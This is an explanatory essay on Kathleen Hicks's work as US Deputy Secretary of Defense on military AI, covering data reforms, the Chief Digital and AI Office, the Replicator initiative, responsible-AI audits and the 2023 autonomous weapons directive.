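# Kathleen Hicks on military AI, the Replicator initiative and autonomous weapons

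## Who Kathleen Hicks is and why she wanted faster military AI

Kathleen Hicks is an American defence official and scholar who served as Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, from February 2021 to January 2025. In that role, she ran much of the US military's work on artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems, which are drones, boats and other machines that can work without constant human direction. She reorganised the department's data and AI offices, oversaw an update of its policy on autonomous weapons, and in August 2023 announced the Replicator initiative, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She cited China as the reason for nearly all of this work.

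Hicks joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense as a civil servant in 1993 and held senior policy posts there under President Obama. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, where she is now a fellow, she then directed the international security programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and held a scholar's post at Johns Hopkins University. She was the 35th deputy secretary of defense and, as DefenseScoop (2025) noted, the first woman the Senate confirmed in the job.

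### What a deputy secretary can decide

At a public interview in October 2024, CSIS's *Pentagon Priorities Amid Polycrises with Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks*, the host called her the department's chief operating officer. The comparison is fair as far as it goes. A deputy secretary shapes the five-year budget plan, issues orders that bind the whole department and can make a named official responsible for fixing a problem. Hicks usually did this alongside the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. The two chaired meetings together most weeks, as Hicks and Sherman, in *Move Fast and Scale*, recall. (Aaron Sherman was her speechwriter, and their history of Replicator is an insiders' account with an obvious stake in how the story comes out.)

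A deputy secretary's power has limits. She answers to the secretary. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments run their own weapons programmes, and a reform that the Pentagon was still absorbing in January 2021 had also given them more of the oversight of those programmes. Above all, Congress controls the money. The Pentagon can move approved funds from one purpose to another, which it calls reprogramming, but it needs Congress's consent above a set amount. Hicks and her colleagues wanted more freedom. Senate appropriators refused in July 2023, saying that a blanket power to start programmes outside the yearly budget would undermine Congress's constitutional authority over spending.

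Late budgets made things worse, because Hicks could set priorities for AI and still wait months for the money to act on them. When Congress misses its budget deadline, it passes a continuing resolution, which largely freezes each line of spending at its previous level. Hicks and Sherman calculated that the department had spent nearly five years in total under these resolutions since 2011. ExecutiveBiz reported that in February 2024 Hicks told an audience one regional commander had complained of AI projects "dead in the water" without that year's appropriation.

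### Her views before 2021

Much of what Hicks later argued was already widely accepted in the Pentagon in the 2010s as part of a strategy called the Third Offset. An offset makes up for an opponent's greater numbers with better technology and better ways of using it. The first relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and the second on precision weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. The third began in 2014, when Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel warned that the US could no longer take its military dominance for granted (Congressional Research Service, *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?*, 2017). Other countries had bought missiles and precision-strike systems that could keep US forces out of a region.

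Robert Work, then deputy secretary, saw the remedy in advances in AI and autonomy, which he said would lead to a new era of people and machines working and fighting together, in remarks carried in DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016). Unlike with the first two offsets, nobody knew what the end state would look like, as a Brookings commentary on Work's plans pointed out. The funding also differed. The Pentagon had paid for most of the technology behind the first two offsets, but commercial firms were developing almost all of the technology for the third, according to CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. The military now had to buy its edge from companies that did not depend on it, a problem on which Hicks spent most of her time in office.

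CSIS held a conference on the strategy in October 2016 and published a report on it the next year, which its website lists under Hunter, Coll and Hicks. *Assessing the Third Offset Strategy* found that rivals close to the US in strength had sought ways around its overwhelming conventional forces, and that planners could no longer treat technological superiority as the norm. Because the report summarises what officials, officers and industry speakers said at the conference, it is better evidence of what people in Hicks's professional circle thought than of views particular to her.

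The same goes for the National Defense Strategy Commission, a twelve-member panel, including Hicks, that Congress set up to review the Pentagon's 2018 strategy. That strategy had adopted many Third Offset ideas, according to RAND's history of the effort. The commission's report, *Providing for the Common Defense* (2018), warned that the US might struggle to win, or might lose, a war against China or Russia, and it named AI among the technologies in which rivals were investing heavily. By the time the Senate took up her nomination in February 2021, Hicks had settled on China as the main problem. She said in the CSIS interview that China's military expansion was the challenge she had expected when she took the job and the one she faced.

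### The argument about China

Hicks said in September 2023 that China's advantage was mass, which she defined as more ships, more missiles and more forces. In the same speech, reported in the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she said China had spent twenty years building a military "carefully crafted to blunt the operational advantages we've enjoyed for decades". If she is right, the US gains less each time it buys more of the ships and aircraft that China has already planned for. It would do better with systems that are harder to plan for, and it would need to keep changing them.

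The third step in Hicks's argument is that the US is better than China at inventing and adapting. In a March 2024 speech covered in Nextgov's *Pentagon official says US values will outcompete Beijing in AI* (2024), she listed better chips, talent, schools and allies. US military AI learns from decades of real operations, including years in war zones, she said in Tampa, according to Inside Defense, and China's forces have no comparable record of recent combat. She also argued that an open society does not force its researchers to follow a party line, and that if a clever sergeant rewrites a piece of software, the whole force can adopt it. She drew the sergeant example from Ukraine, in a January 2024 interview that the venture capital firm a16z published.

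Hicks's aim was deterrence. She argued that AI can improve the speed, quality and accuracy of commanders' decisions, and that an opponent who expects to face faster and better decisions has less reason to start a war. Cheap autonomous systems serve the same aim by helping a determined defender stop a larger attacker from getting what it wants. In her last major speech in office, "Outpacing the PRC", given at Johns Hopkins in January 2025, she described the goal as preventing a war if possible by being able to win one if necessary. Breaking Defense's *Words matter, and other advice for Trump's incoming team* (2025) gives the fullest press account of the speech.

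The first two steps are widely accepted in Washington, but the third is weak. In *Beyond the Third Offset*, the defence analyst James Hasik (2018) had already doubted that autonomy and AI would give the US a lasting advantage, or that they would obviously offset an opponent's strengths. Other countries can buy commercial technology, and China has a large commercial sector of its own. Small drones are an awkward case for Hicks because she wanted large numbers of them. She and Sherman concede that the Chinese firm DJI had nearly cornered the market for small drones and many of their parts, and that the American drone industry was not mature enough to supply cheap ones. American ingenuity had not prevented this, so their account supports a narrower claim, that the US had good designs and prototypes but was slow to turn them into products.

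### Responsible use, and the charge of racing

Hicks also argued that caution in using AI was a competitive advantage. In March 2024 she said the US led in AI because its system of innovation drew on a free society "committed to responsible-use values and ideals". She said the lead would go to whichever country used the technology "better, faster, smarter and safer". She added that the Pentagon always had a human responsible for the use of force and did not use AI to censor or repress people.

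Hicks gave two reasons why good conduct would produce an advantage. The first was that engineers and companies are more willing to work with a military that represents the country's values. Her own account gives this mixed support. Asked in an interview at an event a16z hosted why Silicon Valley had warmed to the Pentagon, she gave most of the credit to world events, such as China's treatment of Hong Kong, which had shown people the risks of falling behind. Her second reason was that safer weapons are more effective. "Safety is vital to effectiveness for us," she said in the same interview, calling the two "one and the same". This is plausible, since a commander has little use for a system that fails unpredictably.

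Critics of this kind of competition think it damages safety whatever the competitors intend. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, argued that a mix of competition and cooperation with China would serve the US better than a race. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on its first policy on autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, but that the rivalry could still do harm. Each side fears that the other will field a system first, so each is tempted to cut testing short, and both end up with weapons they understand less well. Machines that react faster than people could also push the pace of fighting beyond human control, which would make a crisis harder to stop. Scharre was writing about the rivalry in general, not about Hicks, but her programme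 is a clear example of what worried him.

Wang reported in *Pentagon unveils AI strategy to boost US 'decision advantage' in China competition* that Hicks, presenting the department's new AI strategy in November 2023, said the US was not seeking an AI arms race with China. Three months later she told an audience of technology and defence firms that the Pentagon did not have "the luxury of choosing" between being responsible and being rapid, according to Inside Defense. Her statement expresses what she wanted, but it does not rule out the mechanism Scharre described, because testing takes time. An official with a two-year deadline may sincerely believe that safety and effectiveness are the same thing and still have to decide, in month twenty, whether a system has had enough trials.

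Hicks conceded more on escalation. A security dilemma arises when one country's defensive preparations look threatening to another, which then arms itself, leaving both less safe. In her speech "Outpacing the PRC", Hicks said that some people thought this was already happening between the US and China, and that the possibility should inform both countries' policies whether or not one agreed. She wanted US activities and messages to maintain deterrence, "not needlessly provoke Beijing into starting a war", as Breaking Defense quoted her. She did not say which activities she would give up for that reason, and in the same speech she praised several new weapons meant for use against China.

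Since leaving office, Hicks has moved further towards the critics, at least on diplomacy. In March 2026 she said that the US and Chinese governments could agree on guidelines for AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China could agree on AI guidelines, says Hicks* (2026). The US government has not kept up her caution about the word "race". A Brookings podcast in June 2026 opened with a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the US "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

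### The valley of death

American inventions give the military an advantage only once they reach troops. Defence officials use the phrase "valley of death" for the gap in which a working prototype fails to become a product that the military buys in quantity. In 2021 Hicks asked Heidi Shyu, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to map the route from laboratory to field. Hicks and Sherman write that the map showed several valleys rather than one. Projects failed between basic research and advanced development, between the prototype and a formal programme with its own budget line, and between that programme and production at a useful scale. Some of these failures are healthy, because the military cannot buy everything, but good products failed as well, and established contractors had an unfair advantage over newcomers.

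Her staff counted more than 40 barriers, among them slow security clearances and poor training for the people who buy weapons. On a trip to California in April 2022, she noticed that the companies and young Space Force officers she met were describing well-known problems that nobody had fixed.

She had also watched the military services resist uncrewed aircraft for years. Robert Gates, defence secretary from 2006 to 2011, had struggled to persuade Air Force leaders that drones were part of their future. Later, while Hicks was overseeing how well the Pentagon's investments matched its strategy, the Navy scaled back its plans for a carrier-based scout and strike drone, which became a refuelling tanker. Hicks and Sherman accept that this may have been the wisest course for that programme, but they still concluded from it that autonomy would advance slowly unless someone at the top pushed for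 it.

Gates had shown that pushing could work. He rushed tens of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan, and casualties among troops riding in them were about 75 percent lower than in Humvees. But he had a war, an almost unlimited budget and a vehicle that firms already knew how to build. Hicks had none of these, so she began with smaller experiments. One scheme paid for field trials of promising equipment, and nine of its first 23 projects were mature enough to pass to the services. Another sent teams to clear obstacles from programmes that were running late, and Hicks and Sherman estimate that it brought delivery forward by two to four years on average. These figures come from her own office, and passing a project to a service does not mean that the service will buy it in bulk. Replicator was later meant to address that last step, from prototype to mass production.

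### Public money and private capital

AI took a small share of the budgets that Hicks helped to write. For fiscal 2022 the Pentagon requested $874 million for AI within its research and development accounts. It requested $1.8 billion for fiscal 2024 and the same amount for fiscal 2025. Some of the apparent doubling may come from a wider definition, because the 2024 figure also covered data management and workforce training. That figure was about 0.2 percent of the $842 billion that the Pentagon sought for 2024. It did not include a further $1.4 billion for linking sensors, commanders and weapons across the services.

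Private investors were putting in far more. The interviewer at the a16z event said that venture capitalists had invested about $100 billion in defence since 2021, and that investors were worried because Pentagon orders had not kept up. Hicks replied that the department had plenty of money for procurement and that the question was what it bought.

The Office of Strategic Capital, which the Pentagon set up in December 2022, works on the investors' side of that problem. It lends to companies that make critical technologies and components, so that a firm can buy machinery for a factory and repay the loan over years. It can also guarantee private loans. The government then covers losses if the borrower defaults, which makes banks and funds willing to finance plants they would otherwise think too risky. Most borrowers repay, so Congress has to set aside only the expected losses, and a modest appropriation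 can support lending many times its size. In its first loan programme, announced in September 2024, the office offered $984 million for equipment, in loans of $10 million to $150 million. A loan can help a company build a production line, but sales of military products still depended on the services choosing to buy them.

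## Building the data, offices and software for AI

Hicks began her AI programme with the Pentagon's data, which Hicks and Sherman describe as "heavily siloed and uneven". Each service, agency and weapons programme had built databases for its own purposes. Two programmes might number the same part differently, store records in formats only their contractors' software could read, or deny outsiders access to their records.

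Such barriers block AI both in training and in use. Developers train a machine-learning model on past examples, so a team that cannot find or open the right records has nothing to train it on. The finished model also needs current data. If someone has to export a spreadsheet by hand each morning, the commander gets answers that can be a day out of date.

### The data decrees

In May 2021, three months into the job, Hicks set out five rules, which she called data decrees, in a memo to the department's leaders, the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021):

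1. Share data as widely as possible, because all of it belongs to the department as a whole.
2. List data in a common catalogue, along with the technical details that other systems need to connect to it.
3. Give data automated interfaces that outside systems can reach and machines can read, using industry standards that no vendor owns.
4. Store data so that it does not depend on particular hardware or software.
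5. Follow the best industry practice on security, including encryption, monitoring and control over who has access.

Hicks gave the department's chief data officer access to all its data and a role in settling disputes over who else could see it. She also made Advana, a platform developed in the comptroller's office, the single authoritative source of figures for the Pentagon's leaders. Anyone who wanted to use a rival platform needed approval. Her management meetings would rely on Advana, so offices had a practical reason to supply it with data.

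The decrees remained in force after Hicks left, but many offices were slow to obey them. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered their enforcement and gave the services and agencies 30 days to hand over the catalogues that Hicks had required in 2021 (Department of War, 2026). "Too much of our data is stranded," he said in a speech that month, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The order suggests that some offices were not following the decrees, although a new secretary has reason to describe what he inherited as poor.

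Hegseth also gave the decrees more force. Officials in the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which Hicks created after issuing the decrees, can now direct the release of any of the department's data to people with the right clearance, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). AFACPO's *January 9 Memoranda Set New Direction for Innovation Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an order to restructure Advana around a "War Data Platform", with a dedicated system for financial management.

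### Sending experts to the commands

Hicks followed the decrees in June 2021 with the AI and Data Acceleration initiative, which sent small teams of specialists to the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or function. Until then, the Pentagon's AI work had come largely from scattered projects in the military services. Breaking Defense's *Hicks Will Send AI Data Experts to Combatant Commanders* (2021) pointed out that the new effort was centrally directed, and Hicks and Sherman say that central funds paid for the experts.

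Hicks planned two kinds of team. Operational data teams would catalogue a command's data and automate the feeds that informed its decisions. Teams of AI experts would then build tools on those feeds, for example to combine readings from several sensors or assign aircraft and ships to tasks. She wanted data teams at the first group of commands within 90 days and the first AI team in the field by the end of the year, according to her order, the Department of Defense's *Accelerating Data and Artificial Intelligence for the Warfighter* (2021).

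The Department of Defense's *Hicks Announces New Artificial Intelligence Initiative* said the data teams were to stay until a command could manage without them, while the AI specialists were "flyaway" teams. AFCEA's *Combatant Commands to Host Data Analytics Teams* reported that some visits would last days and others three years. Hicks also wanted the teams to report the network faults and policies that hindered them, so that the Pentagon could fix them for everyone.

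The idea came from David Spirk, then the chief data officer, and Radha Plumb, then Hicks's chief of staff. Hicks and Sherman write that the initiative was meant partly to show the value of AI to the commanders who would use it in war. Hicks conceded in her June speech that military AI had often looked like more rhetoric than action.

### One office in place of four

By late 2021 responsibility for data and AI still lay with several bodies. In December Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO, which opened on 1 February 2022 and absorbed four of them:

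- the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which developed AI for the military
- the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists who worked on digital problems across the department
- the office of the chief data officer
- the office that ran Advana, which Hicks added in February

The head of the CDAO reported directly to Hicks. Under her memo *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), the office inherited access to all Department of Defense data, the AI centre's authority to buy technology, and special hiring powers. It could also ask for waivers from internal rules, and whoever was responsible for the rule had to answer within a fixed time.

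The merger was incomplete in one respect because a 2019 law required the chief data officer to report through the department's chief information officer, who runs its computer networks. Hicks told the CDAO to draft a change to the law. She also asked for a charter by 1 June 2022 that would set out the new office's powers. The charter took much longer, and the Pentagon's Inspector General later described the consequences of the delay.

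### The 2023 strategy

In November 2023 Hicks published the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*, which replaced its 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy. The central idea is a pyramid called the AI hierarchy of needs, with good data at the base. Analysis comes next, meaning the measures and charts that help leaders understand their operations. Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for applying its ethical principles to AI, is at the top. This order explains why Hicks started with the decrees, because a model trained on bad records will give bad advice however carefully its designers apply ethical principles.

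The 2018 strategy had stressed central infrastructure for developing AI. The new one left most data with the offices that produced it. Each office would treat its data as a product, with a named owner, quality standards and users to satisfy. The department made an exception for platforms on which engineers build AI, because it had too few experts to staff many of them. Before writing its own software, an office was to look for something the military already had and then for something it could buy.

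The strategy is also iterative, so developers release a simple version early and improve it as people use it. A commander who wants an advanced planning model might first get a dashboard, which would help clarify what the model should do. Craig Martell, the first permanent head of the CDAO, said the department had chosen not to pick "a handful of AI-enabled warfighting capabilities", because what won today might not win tomorrow (Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023)).

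This approach suits office software, where users can report a mistake and developers can correct it the next day, but it is harder to apply to weapons. The department wrote that it would manage risk "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment", with testers involved throughout. That makes sense only if early failures do little harm, and some military failures kill people. Decentralisation also carried a risk, because somebody had to check whether dozens of organisations were following the strategy.

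### CJADC2 and the "minimum viable capability"

The largest intended use of this work was Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the US services and allies. Hicks had launched the 2021 teams to speed it up. On 21 February 2024 she announced that a first version was "real and ready now" (Clark, 2024, *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability*). She called it a minimum viable capability, a term adapted from the software industry for the simplest usable version.

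It came out of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, which began at the commands that defend North America, according to the experiments' director, Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD*. Hicks told the CDAO to relaunch the series in 2022. About every three months, officers and engineers tried out software in working military headquarters. In summer 2023, Hicks gave the office until the end of the year to turn the experiments into something commanders could use. According to ExecutiveGov (2023), the eighth round, in December, focused on global integration and joint fires (strikes that several services coordinate).

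The team met the deadline partly by limiting what it built. "We essentially went with what we had for the most part," Strohmeyer told Breaking Defense (2024). The result combined existing software, live data and new ways of working to let the combatant commands and the Joint Staff follow events around the world and coordinate a response. Strohmeyer said they were already using it in real operations, though on a smaller scale than he wanted because Congress had not passed that year's budget. In DefenseScoop's *What's next for the new CJADC2 minimum viable capability* (2024), Martell said it covered only the first set of uses, and "not all of them by a longshot".

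Hicks would not say where the system was or what it was for, and Martell's team declined to name any application or region. Hicks described it as fast and "extremely reliable", but outsiders cannot judge either claim without knowing the system's task.

*Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives a much less favourable picture of the wider effort. GAO found that after six years the services were pursuing CJADC2 projects largely in isolation and without clear goals, and warned that they would probably deliver slowly and inefficiently, "if at all". This is compatible with Hicks's announcement, because her team had built a tool for senior headquarters, where a deputy secretary could push it through. Connecting the services' own sensors and weapons meant changing programmes that the services controlled.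 In early 2024 Strohmeyer was still hoping to learn from an Army exercise what data the services needed and could provide. The experiments continue, and the CDAO now describes CJADC2 as a series of connected capabilities rather than a single system.

### Generative AI

Large language models, which produce text by predicting likely words, came into wide public use with ChatGPT in late 2022. In August 2023 Hicks set up Task Force Lima in the CDAO to guide what she called the "exploration and responsible fielding" of such systems, Inside Defense reported. By November the department had found more than 180 possible uses, from analysing battlefield assessments to summarising data, some of it classified, according to *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden's executive order* (Demarest, 2023). Few if any of these were finished tools.

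Hicks was cautious about buying it. She told reporters that most commercial systems built on these models "aren't yet technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles" (ExecutiveGov, 2023). But she did not stop experiments, and some parts of the department had trained models on Pentagon data. Staff were already using a few of these in their daily work.

The task force's final report, CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), partly supported her caution. The models invented facts, nobody could fully explain their answers, and the methods for testing them were limited. They also posed a problem specific to secret work, because harmless facts can become classified when combined, and language models are good at combining them.

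Other obstacles lay within the Pentagon. Even the most advanced pilot projects were short of computing power, the buying process suited hardware better than software, and security approvals could not keep up with new models. The task force wanted more access to leading commercial models and faster growth of two secure in-house chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, so that staff would not type sensitive material into public ones. It also recommended that it be shut down and that the CDAO lead the remaining work.

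In December 2024 the CDAO launched the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a $100 million programme to develop new uses of AI tools, according to the Mack Institute at the Wharton School. Hicks left office the next month, so any results would come under her successors.

The Pentagon under Hegseth has adopted the commercial models that Hicks distrusted. In December 2025 Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a site that offers a version of Google's Gemini to the department's 3 million personnel, and in January 2026 he said that the site would add another company's models (GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*). Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to put models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. Hicks's distrust may still have been justified in 2023, because the models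 have improved greatly since then.

### What the auditors found

The DoD Inspector General (2024) evaluated the CDAO's work on strategy and policy in a report published that November. In June 2024, seven months after Hicks published the strategy, the plan for carrying it out was still a draft. The charter, two years past her deadline, and a companion policy on AI were also still drafts. Officials blamed the number of offices they had to consult and a shortage of staff to publish policies.

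The delay caused confusion. Hicks had put the CDAO in charge of "digital infrastructure", but the chief information officer was already responsible for the department's information systems, and the two offices disagreed about what the phrase covered. The Inspector General also found more than 60 laws, directives and other documents that still assigned duties to the four bodies Hicks had merged. The draft policies dealt with only six of these documents.

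The CDAO neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. John Turner, its acting deputy chief for policy, replied that staff were already following written guidance, and that this guidance needed no separate approval because the department had formally approved the strategy. He granted that the Pentagon might not be getting the full benefits of AI, but blamed its siloed organisations. The Inspector General had no evidence for that explanation and did not adopt it. After receiving the finished guidance, the Inspector General closed the recommendation on the plan and left the one on policy open.

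The Inspector General had also planned to assess how well the CDAO bought and developed AI, but narrowed the evaluation to policy after finding gaps there, so the report does not show whether the products were any good. The department has struggled to close those gaps. The CDAO issued its charter in November 2024, according to updates to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but in August 2025 the department realigned the office and ordered a revision. A year later, officials were still working on the revised charter and on the directive that would define who does what on AI. They expected to finish by April 2027, more than five years after Hicks created the office.

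The department has met the other six of that GAO report's seven recommendations. One concerned the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for building AI. The Pentagon moved key parts of it into Advana and later dropped the platform in favour of alternatives, which GAO accepted.

Staffing is the other weak point. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. It had defined the types of AI work, but had not assigned anyone to label them in its personnel records or set a timetable for doing so. Without that information, it could not forecast how many specialists it would need, although the 2023 strategy depended on having them throughout the department.

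The department partly agreed with GAO's three recommendations. In August 2024 it promised to label the jobs by September 2026 and to finish identifying the workforce by the end of March 2027, but said it would need more money. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information, and all three recommendations remained open.

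## Rules for responsible AI and human judgment over weapons

Hicks inherited the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and had to decide who would put them into practice. The department had adopted five in February 2020, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets them out:

- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgment and care, and stay responsible for how they develop and use AI.
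- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand how a system works and can audit its methods and data.
- **Reliable:** each system has defined uses, and the department tests it for them throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

In a memo of 26 May 2021, Hicks reaffirmed the principles and named six areas of work, or "tenets": governance, trust in AI among the troops who use it, the life cycle of AI products, checking requirements, cooperation with allies and industry, and the workforce. A Responsible AI Working Council, with members from across the department, was to coordinate the work.

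The council prepared the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which was published in June 2022 and divided the six tenets into 64 lines of effort. The CDAO was to write guidance and policy, while the services and agencies did most of the work. According to GAO, they had to find their own staff and money for it. One of their first tasks was to appoint a responsible AI lead.

### GAO's 2026 audit

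GAO reported on the results in October 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) noted that 29 of the 64 efforts were incomplete as of April 2026. The CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was reorganising, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

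The working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, officials in four parts of the department ran into problems they thought the council could have helped with. The council has met since, but it still has no charter defining its role or how often it should meet. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staffing shortage.

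Hicks bears some responsibility, since the council stopped meeting while she was in office and had gone more than three years without a charter. The staffing figure is weaker evidence about her record, because it dates from a year after she left.

GAO also asked ten services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten projects cannot represent the department, which had counted 378 by February 2026. But the answers, given in the summer of 2025, suggest that the tenets had not reached every project team four years after the memo.

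Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy kept the term "Responsible AI" but changed its meaning. GAO found that the strategy tied the term to using models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses.

### How Directive 3000.09 classifies a weapon

Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, has more force than the pathway because some weapons need approval under it to go ahead. Ash Carter issued it in 2012, when he held Hicks's post, and Hicks approved a new version that took effect on 25 January 2023. It covers armed drones and guided munitions but not cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

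Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons differ mainly in who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, provided the operator keeps control of the selection.

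A loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area before diving into its target and exploding, can be either semi-autonomous or autonomous. It is semi-autonomous if an operator watches the video feed, picks out one tank or a particular formation of tanks, and orders an attack, even though the munition then follows the target and steers itself in. It remains semi-autonomous if jamming cuts the radio link on the way.

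The operator could instead send the same munition to a stretch of road, set to attack any tank of a certain model. The software would then analyze the camera images, select a tank and attack it. This use is autonomous because, under the directive, a model of tank is a type of target and not a specific group of targets.

Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can have identical hardware, and may differ only in a software setting. The directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous. However, it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously, and that intention is easier to change than the hardware. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the military already fields some weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous ones, relying on doctrine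 alone to limit their use. A commander who let such a weapon choose its own targets without approval would break the directive, but the weapon might not prevent it.

### Judgment, testing and senior review

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. In the second example, the commander exercises judgment by choosing the weapon, the road, the time and the type of target. The munition must stay within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or request further instructions.

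Both kinds also need realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, however the Pentagon buys them. Testers look for unexpected behaviour and weaknesses to cyberattack, and check that engineers can quickly reprogram AI software with new data. They test again after changes to make sure safety features still work. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This is a lower standard than the least possible risk, which the directive says a weapon could achieve by never attacking anything.

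Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, check that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and comes with a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The three then check that tests have shown the weapon works, that operators have adequate training and that lawyers have completed their review. Substantial changes to the algorithms, mission or targets require new approvals.

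Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, from sudden or massed attacks
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that target equipment, such as incoming missiles, and not people.

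The deputy secretary can also waive senior review in cases of urgent military need, a power that Hicks held. Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews can request a waiver. A programme with a waiver must still meet the directive's separate requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment, but the senior officials do not have to confirm that it has.

### What changed from 2012

The new version grew from 15 pages to 24, adding the ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise programmes on whether they need review. Experts told Breaking Defense that it made the process clearer without imposing major new limits on autonomous weapons. It also changed "human operator" in the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon to "operator".

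Two other changes gave the military more freedom. The 2023 text added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, and it dropped the 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not pick new targets if they lost contact with their operators.

A former official whose office rewrote the directive wrote in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon had believed it prohibited autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine had also shown that a military might want them because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. By the official's account, a main purpose of the update was to tell weapon developers what they were allowed to do.

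### Hicks's position

In an opinion article in June 2023 and a press briefing that November, Hicks said that a human is always responsible for the use of force. This means that somebody decides to use the weapon, within limits and under the law of war, and answers for that decision. The directive does not guarantee that a person will approve every strike. When Hicks announced the new directive, she said it would keep the US a leader in "not only developing and deploying new systems, but also safety", as Edwards (2023) reported.

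The US government made a stricter promise about nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said a human would stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using them.

The difference between responsibility and approval became important in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the Pentagon's rejection of those limits a clear sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. But Anthropic's limit on weapons was stricter than Hicks's own policy, since the directive allows fully autonomous weapons that pass review, so the dispute is weak evidence that her successors abandoned her rules on autonomy.

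The US promoted similar standards abroad through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in The Hague in February 2023. In October 2024 Hicks told a forum that almost 60 countries, including the US, had endorsed it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use*. She said that shared values "set us apart from our strategic competitors". The declaration is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia had endorsed it, so it was mostly useful for aligning countries already friendly to the US.

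### The dispute over "appropriate"

Critics say that "appropriate levels of human judgment" could describe anything from an hour's study of a target to a glance at a screen. In September 2025, 42 states called instead for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. "Meaningful" is hardly more precise than "appropriate", though "control" suggests a person can still change what the weapon does. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum time for a decision before an autonomous weapon can kill, which would be easier to measure.

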